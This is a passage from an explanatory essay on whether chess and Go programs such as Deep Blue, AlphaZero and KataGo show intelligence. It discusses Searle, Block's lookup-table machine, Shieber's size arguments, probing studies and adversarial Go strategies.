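The most common complaint was about Deep Blue's method. In *Man v machine*, Lockwood, a philosopher at Oxford, contrasted the computer's 200 million positions a second with perhaps two for a human player. Most of its calculation went into moves that a good player would dismiss immediately. He described much of what people called artificial intelligence as incredibly rapid "artificial stupidity".

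The computer scientist Drew McDermott agreed that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent, but thought the blindness of its individual steps was a bad reason for saying so. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he argues that any real explanation of intelligence must eventually refer to parts that aren't intelligent. No single neuron understands chess, and the steps inside a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind as Deep Blue's.

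McDermott also distrusted people's accounts of their own thinking. A grandmaster might unconsciously compare a position with 10,000 others and notice only the good idea that results. We would call that insight, but if a computer made the same comparisons, we could see every laborious step.

In "Higher Games", an essay for MIT Technology Review (2007), Daniel Dennett described Kasparov's brain as a "massively parallel search engine" with excellent ways of avoiding unpromising moves. He accepted that Kasparov and Deep Blue examined very different sets of positions. But since nobody knew how Kasparov's brain worked, he thought there was no evidence that it chose moves in a fundamentally different way from Deep Blue.

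This is an overstatement, because psychologists did have some evidence. Hoekenga describes how Neil Charness followed one player's progress from weak amateur to leading Canadian master. After nine years, the player knew far more about chess but didn't analyse positions any more extensively. Masters also remember real positions much better than random ones. Together, these findings suggest that people improve mainly by learning to recognise patterns. Dennett could reply that recognising a pattern also takes a great deal of unconscious computation, and it surely does. But if all such computation counts as search, saying that Kasparov and Deep Blue both searched isn't very informative.

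The philosopher Tim van Gelder defended Deep Blue differently in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997). He argued that no computer could play good chess by mindless search alone, because there are too many possibilities. Deep Blue needed rules of thumb based on human experience, so he concluded that it thought about its moves. He was right about the scoring function, which contained a lot of chess knowledge. But much of the pruning required no chess knowledge, as in the example above, where the program abandoned move B only because 2 is less than 3.

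A difference in method doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent. If one pupil solves an equation with algebra and another tries whole numbers until one works, both have found the answer. The method matters because it helps us predict how each pupil will do on other equations. The second will probably get stuck if the answer is a fraction. Deep Blue's method is likewise useful mainly as evidence that the machine was narrow. Its chips and its scoring of positions were specific to chess, so its success was unlikely to extend to other tasks.

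### Searle's chess room

Searle complained that Deep Blue didn't know what it was doing. In April 1999, he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books and adapted his Chinese room thought experiment to chess. The man in the room doesn't know how to play chess, or that the symbols he handles stand for positions and moves. With a good enough rule book, he wins games without understanding anything about chess, and Searle thinks the same is true of a computer.

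In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil gave the familiar reply that understanding belongs to the whole system: "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." Searle answered that the man has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, and that adding the rest of the machine doesn't provide one.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, made a similar reply to Searle in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (Moravec, 1999). He estimates that a person following rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. A person who scored one chess position a minute would need more than 68,000 years to do what Deep Blue did in three minutes. Searle thinks such figures are irrelevant, because a billion meaningless steps are still meaningless. But they give us a reason to distrust our intuitions about the room,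 since nobody has ever seen a person carry out such a long procedure by hand.

The computer scientist John McCarthy had tried to separate the man from the system without relying on size. In notes on Searle's earlier argument, preserved in the SAILDART (1990) archive, he distinguished the man's usual personality from a second one produced by the rules the man follows. The second could know Chinese even if the first didn't. So Searle can't infer the system's ignorance directly from the man's, but the distinction doesn't prove that the second personality exists.

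A blog post at ImperialViolet (2002) suggests that the man might start to recognise patterns and become quite good at chess. He might, but he would then be learning for himself as well as following the rules, and Searle's claim is only about what the rules can provide.

A better objection to Searle applies specifically to chess. He says that Deep Blue's symbols could just as well stand for baseball plays or dance steps. But the dance would need a step for every legal chess move, two sides taking turns, and an ending that corresponded to checkmate, so the dancers would be playing chess in an unusual way. People already play it by post, or with bottle caps for pieces, because a rook is anything that plays the role of a rook. Much of what a chess symbol means therefore depends on its relations to other chess symbols, and a chess program keeps track of those relations. The Chinese word for rain,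 by contrast, refers to something outside the language.

Deep Blue still had no information about most of what surrounds a chess game, such as Kasparov's fear or the $700,000 prize for the winner. Searle would also deny that tracking relations between symbols amounts to knowing anything, because he thinks the machine has no mental life.

But he allows two senses of "intelligence". In the psychological sense, he is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks, and a computer isn't a candidate for intelligence at all. In what he calls the observer-relative sense, it is "perfectly legitimate" to say that a chess machine is more intelligent than a person if it gets better results. His argument is about the psychological sense, so it leaves open how much ability Deep Blue had and how far that ability extended.

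If intelligence requires awareness, Deep Blue was not intelligent, because it had none. But the same objection would apply to an unconscious machine that could do everything people can do, so it doesn't explain what was wrong with using chess as the test. Lockwood, who did not admire Deep Blue's methods, also treated awareness as a separate issue. He thought consciousness might be how evolution produced useful behaviour in animals, and that engineers might produce the same behaviour in silicon without it.

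### A machine that could do nothing else

McDermott himself called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He thought the essence of intelligence was the ability to deal creatively with many kinds of situation, and settled on calling it a "little bit" intelligent.

Deep Blue's skill hardly transferred to other tasks, which is the objection that bears most directly on intelligence as a broad capacity. It couldn't play draughts, and its chips had the rules for moving chess pieces built into their circuits. If the chess authorities had changed how knights move, Kasparov could have started playing the new game at once, though perhaps not well, but IBM's engineers would have had to redesign the chips or find a way around them.

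The former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed a milder change, which Dennett discusses in his essay. In Fischer's version, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, which makes most memorised openings useless. Dennett isn't sure whether this would hurt people or computers more. The game could help show how much a player relies on memory, but even a machine that played it perfectly would only have shown that its skill carries over from one form of chess to another.

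IBM said the computer behind Deep Blue would be useful for other things, including traffic control. That would be a kind of transfer, but engineers would have to do it, because nothing Deep Blue gained by playing chess would help it direct cars. They could reuse the fast processors and some of the search methods, but would have to work out what makes a traffic plan good and write a new scoring function.

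Van Gelder thought narrowness was compatible with real intelligence. He considered two tests that René Descartes had suggested for telling people from machines, which were whether they can hold a conversation and do many different things. Deep Blue failed both, but van Gelder distinguished common sense from formal intelligence, which is the ability to deal with self-contained systems that have exact rules. Answering "How are you doing?" properly takes common sense because we have to consider who is asking, in what tone and where, and nobody can list everything that might be relevant, whereas nothing outside the board matters in chess. He concluded that Deep Blue had a significant amount of formal intelligence and no common sense.

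He and McDermott agree about what the machine could do, so their disagreement is mostly about the word. Still, "formal intelligence" is a misleading name for Deep Blue's ability, and "chess skill" is more accurate. "Formal intelligence" suggests a talent for exact systems in general, but Deep Blue couldn't prove a theorem or solve a logic puzzle.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus explained why this kind of skill might tell us little about broader abilities. The day after the match, on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, he said that chess is completely cut off from the rest of human life, so a computer can list the possibilities and calculate. In everyday life there is no complete list, and people depend on a sense of what is relevant that comes partly from having bodies and emotions. He thought the match had no bearing on whether computers would ever be intelligent in our world. Ten years later,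 he told Hoekenga that treating Deep Blue as progress towards human intelligence was like treating an ape's climb up a tree as progress towards the moon.

Dennett, who appeared on the same programme, replied that people talk about intuition when they don't know how something is done, and that we would be impressed by Deep Blue's intuition too if we didn't know how it worked. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks computers can never have everyday competence. But it doesn't weaken Dreyfus's point about the match, because even if a computer could acquire common sense, winning at chess wouldn't show that it had.

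### The AI effect

Shannon wrote in 1950 that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow their idea of thinking. After Deep Blue won, many people narrowed it. Larry Tesler described this tendency to stop counting a task as requiring intelligence once a machine can do it, which researchers call the AI effect.

Even IBM denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (Taylor and Bringsjord, 1997), an online discussion, quotes the company's answer: "The short answer is 'no.'" Larry Taylor, an AI researcher, called this ridiculous because chess had been one of the field's central problems since the 1950s. IBM's denial is weak evidence about the machine because, as van Gelder pointed out, the company had a commercial reason to avoid looking like a modern Dr Frankenstein.

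One explanation of the AI effect is bias. People like to think they have something machines lack, so they change the standard whenever a machine reaches it. Henry Lieberman, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared AI to a magic trick that no longer seems magical once we know how it works. His colleagues once considered making computers read printed text a hard AI problem, but people stopped calling it AI when the software came free with scanners.

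Kasparov's adviser Frederic Friedel gave another example on the NewsHour, in which Kasparov plays an opponent hidden behind a curtain. If the curtain opens and he sees a person, he says the play was intelligent. If he sees a box, he is supposed to say it was only number crunching, although the moves are the same. Friedel said Kasparov found this distinction merely semantic and cared about the performance.

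Dennett accused Dreyfus of moving the goalposts, saying that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus denied this and said he had only reported in 1965 that no computer could yet play even amateur chess. But some of his contemporaries had understood him differently. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the computer scientist Seymour Papert attacked what he took to be Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess.

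The other explanation is that people were correcting a bad test because they had learned that a win could have another cause. Suppose that before 1997 we gave a broadly intelligent machine a 50 per cent chance of beating the champion, and a narrow one a 1 per cent chance. If the odds that a new machine was broadly intelligent started at 1 to 100, a win would raise them fiftyfold, to 1 to 2. Suppose we then learned that a narrow machine can win through fast search and a carefully tuned scoring function, and raised its chance to 50 per cent as well. Both kinds of machine would then be equally likely to win, so the odds should stay at 1 to 100 after a win.

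These numbers are invented, but they show that we can reasonably change our minds about a test after a machine passes it. A person's win is still informative, because people can't examine 200 million positions a second and have to win in some other way. When Friedel's curtain opens, we learn what else the player can probably do, though nothing new about the quality of the moves.

Both explanations are probably true of different people. Some doubts about chess predated the match, so they can't all have been excuses. Saletan notes that the mathematician John von Neumann had long ago classed chess as mere "computation". Just before the rematch, the pattern recognition researcher David Stork wrote that a win for Deep Blue would end the period when brute force could solve interesting problems in AI. But Saletan also reports that many visitors to IBM's website decided chess was a poor test of intelligence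 only after Kasparov had lost.

It was right to stop treating skill at chess as evidence of broad intelligence, because engineers had shown how a machine could win without having it. Anyone dismissing the next test a machine passes would need to show that broad intelligence isn't needed for that test either.

To guard against bias, Dennett sensibly suggested naming the tasks in advance. On the NewsHour, he asked Dreyfus what Cog, a humanoid robot then in development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would never be able to do. Dreyfus answered that Cog would never understand natural language if its programmers relied on symbols and rules, but that a computer simulating the brain's neurons might well be intelligent. Language models use neural networks instead of handwritten rules, so their success is consistent with this prediction. But it casts some doubt on his view that making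 sense of the everyday world depends on having a body.

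## Perfect play from a lookup table

Deep Blue had to search for most of its moves, but its designers also gave it lookup tables for positions with five or fewer pieces. A lookup table stores an answer for each possible input. In chess, the input is a position, and the answer is the result if both sides play perfectly, usually with the number of moves needed to reach it. A program with a complete table for an ending can play that ending perfectly without analysing anything.

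### Working backwards from checkmate

One of the smallest endings is king and queen against king. Because the board is symmetrical, a computer has to consider only ten squares for Black's king. White's king then has at most 60 squares and the queen at most 62, so there are no more than 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, each with either side to move. The computer first finds every arrangement in which Black is in checkmate, and then works backwards. In this example, letters stand for the columns of the board and numbers for the rows:

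| Step | White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 2 | c6 | h7 | b8 | White | White wins in one move |
| 3 | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | Black loses |
| 4 | c5 | h7 | c8 | White | White wins in two moves |

At step 2, White wins by moving the queen to b7. At step 3, Black's king can go only to b8 or d8. The computer has already marked both resulting positions as wins for White. It marked the one with the king on d8 because the queen can give mate on d7. At step 4, White moves the king to c6 and reaches the position in step 3.

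A position is lost if every legal move loses, and won if at least one move wins. The computer applies these two rules until it finds no new wins or losses. Any position left over is a draw, such as one where Black can safely take the queen.

A capture or a promoted pawn turns one ending into another, so people have to build the tables in order, starting with the fewest pieces. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished a complete set for seven pieces in 2018, after five months of computing. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes. That is about 0.35 bits per position, less than the one bit it would take to store a separate yes or no for each. This compression works because similar positions often have similar outcomes. In one position, White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture, far more than anyone could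 work out at the board.

With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions, about 90 times as many as with seven. *Op1*, from the free chess website Lichess, describes a partial set that covers 1.3 per cent of them and takes up about 69 terabytes. IRL Chess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports that this set includes a win in 584 moves. Lichess says that a full eight-piece set is "not on the horizon".

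Nobody has solved chess, but people have completely solved some simpler games. With perfect play, noughts and crosses is a draw and the first player wins at Connect Four. Draughts is also a draw from the starting position, though nobody has worked out the best move in every position that could arise.

On the website AskPhilosophers, someone asked whether a computer that played from a complete solution of chess would be intelligent. Richard Heck and William Rapaport (2014) both thought not. Heck said that simply making the best move at each stage would involve no intelligence, and Rapaport said that an agent able to do nothing but play chess would hardly be intelligent in general. The questioner had noticed the odd consequence that imperfect play might show more intelligence than perfect play. But this is reasonable if we treat the play as evidence of intelligence. A person who wins a difficult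 ending hasn't memorised trillions of positions, so they must have worked at least some of it out.

The table's skill also doesn't transfer to anything else. Like Deep Blue's chips, the table depends on the exact rules of chess, so changing how the queen moves would make its entries unreliable for every ending with a queen.

### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar table for conversation in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever a questioner types. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

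A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block supposes that a large team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the questioner responds, the machine repeats the search with all three sentences and types the fourth from a matching conversation. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could pass an hour-long version of Turing's test.

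Block compares it with a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in the second game, then copies the second grandmaster's reply in the first game, and so on. His moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters are really playing each other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so a capacity for sensible behaviour is never enough by itself.

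Block accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if their mental processes were very different from ours. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour don't count as intelligent. He also rejects the idea, which Bruiger defends, that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. If people built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. But when Block's machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of.

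Chess tables are different in this respect, because a computer found the 517-move win by checking every position, and no programmer had thought of it. This shows that a machine can surprise its makers without being intelligent. Block argues that his machine would be just as stupid if it had come about by accident, with no programmers, because all it does is match sentences against a list. Looking up a chess position is just as simple.

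*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the problem is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One obvious weakness is that a machine using a table finished last year cannot respond sensibly to questions about this morning's news. Block had anticipated this example and answered that someone like Robinson Crusoe could be intelligent without knowing any recent news.

### How large the tables would have to be

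Block knew his machine was too big to build. He supposed there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

A table for the whole of chess would be much smaller, but still impossible. Tromp, in *John's Chess Playground*, estimates that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. To get this figure, Tromp took a random sample of 2 million positions and, with other people's help, found out which of them could occur in a real game. At the same rate as the seven-piece tables, storing them all would take

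4.8 × 10⁴⁴ × (18.4 × 10¹²) / (4.24 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10⁴³ bytes

If each cubic centimetre held a trillion bits, the table would have about 150,000 times the volume of the Earth. The rate is uncertain because positions with more pieces might compress better or worse, but even a table a thousand times smaller would have about 150 times the Earth's volume.

A program that only had to play from the normal starting position could use a smaller table, because it would never reach positions that its own moves avoid. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering cuts the number of positions searched to roughly twice its square root. With a similar saving, a table for chess might need only about 4 × 10²² positions and 2 × 10²¹ bytes, or a hundred million 20-terabyte disks. This is only a guess, and filling in the table would be far harder than storing it. But the size of the table does depend on the breadth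 of the test, since a machine that can be tested from any legal position needs an entry for every one.

Conversation gives an examiner even more freedom. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues that this freedom lets even a short conversation rule out a lookup table.

He begins with sampling. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, and a judge picks k conversations at random. The probability that it responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that keeps passing can therefore almost certainly respond sensibly in most of the conversations the judge didn't try. If it relies on a table, the table must cover most of those conversations.

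Shieber then calculates how long a conversation such a table could cover. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character about doubles the number of entries. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits, which Shieber generously raises to 10²⁰⁰. Since log₂ 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 664, a table that filled the universe could cover conversations of only about 664 characters, which is roughly 133 words or 40 seconds of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be about 4,000 characters.

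Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounts for the time signals take to cross the machine, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A table with a one-mile radius and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

Both sides of this argument are older than Block's paper. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, notes that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched a similar machine in 1956. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* reports that Jack Copeland finds the reply about limited storage in Turing's remarks in a 1952 broadcast.

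### Possibility and evidence

Shieber agrees with Block that the machine is possible in principle. Block needs only that possibility, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary example can refute a definition. If someone defined a triangle as a shape with three equal sides, we could refute the definition by describing a triangle with unequal sides, even if nobody had ever drawn one.

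Shieber replies that when a real machine keeps passing a broad test, we have the evidence to rule out that it has simply memorised every answer. Its success may still have some other explanation besides intelligence. Shieber himself says the reply defeats only Block's argument and doesn't show that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence.

Block also considers changing the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it can reply sensibly without resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He answers that this concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on how the machine works. He is right, but Shieber shows that we can check the condition from outside if we know roughly how big the machine is.

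The check works only if the judge's questions are hard to predict. Block suggests combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone mentioned their father, ELIZA might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block thinks this combination might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention during a long test. Shieber similarly warns about demonstrations in which the questioner keeps to subjects the program can handle.

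A fixed benchmark is an extreme case of a predictable test. If it has 1,000 published questions, a table of the answers would fit on a phone, so a perfect score doesn't rule out memorisation. The strength of the evidence against memorisation depends on how many questions the examiner could have asked. Some people argued in 2026 that language models are not lookup tables, but even if that's right, the models could have memorised the answers to a particular test.

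### How much compression counts as understanding?

A machine that passes a broad test but is too small to hold a lookup table must be using a more compact method. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, discusses what that method might be. Critics of Searle reply that a compact, efficient program could hold a conversation only if it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson calls this reply "extremely interesting" but doesn't endorse it. It would mean that a small program had a mind because it was small, while a huge table with exactly the same behaviour had none.

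Aaronson draws the more modest conclusion that nobody can argue that a computer couldn't pass Turing's test without discussing how much time or memory it would need, because a table covering every conversation of limited length is finite. A sceptic could still claim that no program can be much more efficient than the table. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this, and says that even if it were true, there would be little hope of proving it with current mathematics.

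Short rules can also be very narrow. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers below ten billion would need 10²⁰ entries, while the rules of long multiplication fit on a page. A pocket calculator uses a small set of rules instead of the table, but it can only do arithmetic. If every compact program counted as understanding its subject, we would have to say that a calculator understands numbers.

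Making a table smaller doesn't necessarily add understanding either. Chinook's *Endgame Databases*, made for a draughts program, cover 443,748,401,247 positions in less than 2.7 gigabytes. That is about a twentieth of a bit per position, much less than the chess tables use, but the program still just looks up the result.

The most extreme compression of chess is a program that searches every continuation to the end of the game. It could be only a few pages long and would in principle play perfectly, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. Size is therefore a poor measure unless we also count time, and even a small, fast program might work for only one kind of problem.

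Block thinks his machine lacks "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, but he admits he can't say exactly what it is. The ending of king and queen against king suggests a more practical test. A beginner can learn to drive Black's king to the edge with the queen, bring up White's king and give mate, while avoiding stalemate. This advice replaces tens of thousands of entries, though it may take more moves than the table would. It also works on a ten-by-ten board, for which the table has no entries. Someone who can adapt the method to that board understands something about the ending that isn't in the table, even if they know little about the rest of chess.

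## Programs that learned chess and Go

Grandmasters supplied much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge, and engineers built the rules of the game into its chips. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules. It learned by playing against itself and became stronger than the best existing programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its success therefore can't come from its makers' knowledge of chess, or from a lookup table, which would have to be impossibly large.

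### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search that improve each other, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move to guide the search. It also estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before training, the numbers inside the network are random, so its probabilities and estimates are useless.

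The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, follows one line of play at a time. At each step it favours moves the network rates highly, moves that have worked well so far and moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the game's result, and the search adds this estimate to its record for every move that led there. In training, the program repeats this about 800 times before each move, then usually plays the move the search has tried most often.

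Suppose a position has three legal moves:

| Move | Network's suggestion | Times the search tried it | Share of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 200 | 25% |
| B | 30% | 560 | 70% |
| C | 10% | 40 | 5% |

The network preferred A, but the search found that B led to better positions. Training then adjusts the network so that it will give B a higher probability next time. It also moves the network's estimate towards the actual result of the game. A single number, the loss, measures how far the network is from both targets:

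loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

In the formula, z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the move's share of the tries. The full formula also has a term that keeps the numbers inside the network small. If the network estimated 0.2 and AlphaZero then won, the loss is 0.64 + 1.09 = 1.73. If training changes the estimate to 0.4 and the probabilities to 40, 50 and 10 per cent, the loss falls to 0.36 + 0.83 = 1.19.

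A better network makes the search more accurate, and a more accurate search gives the network better training targets. All the information ultimately comes from the rules, which determine who has won each game.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program whose makers had refined its scoring rules by hand. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its score of 574.5 points corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. The lead was modest, but AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, and made up for the difference with what its network had learned.

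Stockfish's developers later added a neural network to it. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, was rated 3444.

### What carried over between games

DeepMind used the same learning method and almost the same settings for all three games. The engineers changed only how they described the board and moves to the network, and how much randomness they added to make it explore. This is an advance on Deep Blue, which could play only chess.

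But the engineers trained a separate network for each game, starting from random numbers every time, so nothing AlphaZero learned from chess helped it with Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well.

Whether AlphaZero was a specialist or a generalist depends on whether we count the trained network or the training method as the agent. Each network could play only one game, but the same method could train networks to master several. On Legg and Hutter's formula, the method would score higher than any of the networks it produced, because an agent scores higher if it can learn in many environments.

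The method is still much narrower than human learning. It needs millions of practice games, and it works only on games with exact rules, a clear result and no hidden information. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. Training for chess took about nine hours, equivalent to roughly five years on a single chip. François Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and by that standard this training isn't impressive.

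A small change in the rules shows the difference between the training method and the trained network. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners of the board, and someone who knows ordinary Go can adjust at once. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, couldn't play such variants successfully. Researchers have used AlphaZero to explore new versions of chess proposed by the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, but they retrained it for each set of rules.

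### Human ideas in a network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero's networks might be narrow and still understand their own game, meaning that they have general ideas about it that apply to new positions. But a network can instead do well in training by memorising. When DeepMind trained an AlphaGo network on many positions from the same games, the network memorised who had won those games and did badly on new ones, so the engineers took each position from a different game.

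McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). Each of the network's 20 main layers turns a position into 16,384 numbers. The researchers trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict a concept from a weighted sum of those numbers. The concepts included king safety and whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. They tested the probes on positions from human games that were not used in training.

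One concept was the overall score that an older version of Stockfish gave a position. After enough training, the probe accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in this score. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, without the search.

The network's input fully describes the position, so a probe might compute a concept from that information rather than find it in the network. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes directly on the input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's internal numbers, so the network must have done some of the computation. As a second check, they trained probes to predict random values.

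AlphaZero also learned in a familiar order. The number and value of the pieces began to influence its estimates after about 16,000 steps of training. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only after about 32,000. The relative values it gave the pieces ended up close to those beginners learn from books.

Before seeing these results, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps valued pieces crudely, and that the one from 32,000 valued them well but often misjudged attacks on the king. His account broadly matches the probes. Because he reached it in a completely different way, the agreement makes both results more believable, just as two thermometers that work on different principles are more believable when they agree.

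Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to find in the network. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes establish only a correlation. A probe may be detecting something else that usually accompanies a concept, so it can't show that the network uses the concept to choose moves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero may also have learned chess concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal numbers for patterns that distinguished the sequences of moves it chose from those it rejected. They kept patterns that seemed absent from human games and that helped another AI system learn to choose AlphaZero's moves.

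They then tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn these patterns. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the patterns. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, with some of its analysis, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
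|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles. Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. In one position, most players would capture a pawn and continue attacking the king, but AlphaZero moved its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board.

The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles. The grandmasters could also have learned what sort of move AlphaZero tends to play without learning why such moves are good. However, their comments suggest that they often understood the plans, and one explained how provoking a pawn move would create a weakness to attack later.

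If the improvement is real, AlphaZero's knowledge includes patterns that people can apply to positions they haven't seen. A list of best moves would not give people such patterns unless someone found them in it. This is good evidence that AlphaZero has something like understanding, but only of chess.

### Is this search a kind of insight?

Psychologists who study animals have their own tests for this kind of ability. In one, food hangs from a long string, and a bird has to pull up some of the string, hold it down with a foot and repeat until it can reach the food. Some ravens do this on their first attempt, as if they had worked out the answer before moving.

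In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) compares such behaviour with AlphaGo's. Researchers often explain insight by two abilities: imagining what would happen before acting, and having a general understanding of how things work, such as knowing that a rigid box could serve as a shelf. Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first. Its search tries moves in simulated games, including moves its training didn't favour, and can reject a bad move without playing it.

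But AlphaGo lacks the second ability, because everything it has learned is about one version of Go. Halina says the same of AlphaZero, and concludes that these programs don't have the kind of insight that animals may have. They can still be creative in a different way. AlphaGo made unusual moves that changed how professionals play, perhaps partly because it hadn't learned the proverbs that discourage people from considering such moves.

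The comparison is fair, but the first ability sets a low standard, because Deep Blue also examined moves before playing them, including many that no grandmaster would have considered. Both programs also had an advantage over the raven. Their designers gave them the exact rules for what would follow each move, while a raven has to learn from experience how string behaves.

Animal researchers also consider other explanations for a success. A crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Scientists later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools naturally, so she may have relied partly on an inherited routine. We can look for a simpler explanation of a game program's success by giving it positions that its training didn't prepare it for.

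### Beating the best Go programs

KataGo, a free Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, is much stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained another program to find KataGo's weaknesses. That program learned to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo often didn't defend the ring until it was too late to save it.

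More search didn't reliably solve the problem, since the strategy could work even when KataGo ran its search ten million times per move. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

KataGo's developer added examples of the strategy to its training, and this partly worked. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring strategy won 65 per cent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network. Another version, with a larger ring, won 56 per cent against a May 2024 network that had been trained further. Both win rates were lower than those against the original program.

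People can deal with these positions easily. A beginner learns that an opponent can capture a group of stones, whatever its shape, by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo seems to have learned to judge danger in a way that works for shapes that usually occur in games but not for large rings. It may have had little reason to create such rings when it played against itself.

KataGo could understand something about Go and still lose these games, just as people can see and still be fooled by optical illusions. Its results after further training are better evidence that its understanding is limited. KataGo trained on many examples of the strategy and still lost to a larger ring, whereas a person who had lost to the strategy once could probably learn from a short explanation to watch for rings of any size.

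The losses also show that an Elo rating can miss a player's specific weaknesses. KataGo's rating correctly predicts that it would beat nearly all professionals playing normally, but not that a much weaker player could beat it with an unusual plan.

### Learning chess from text

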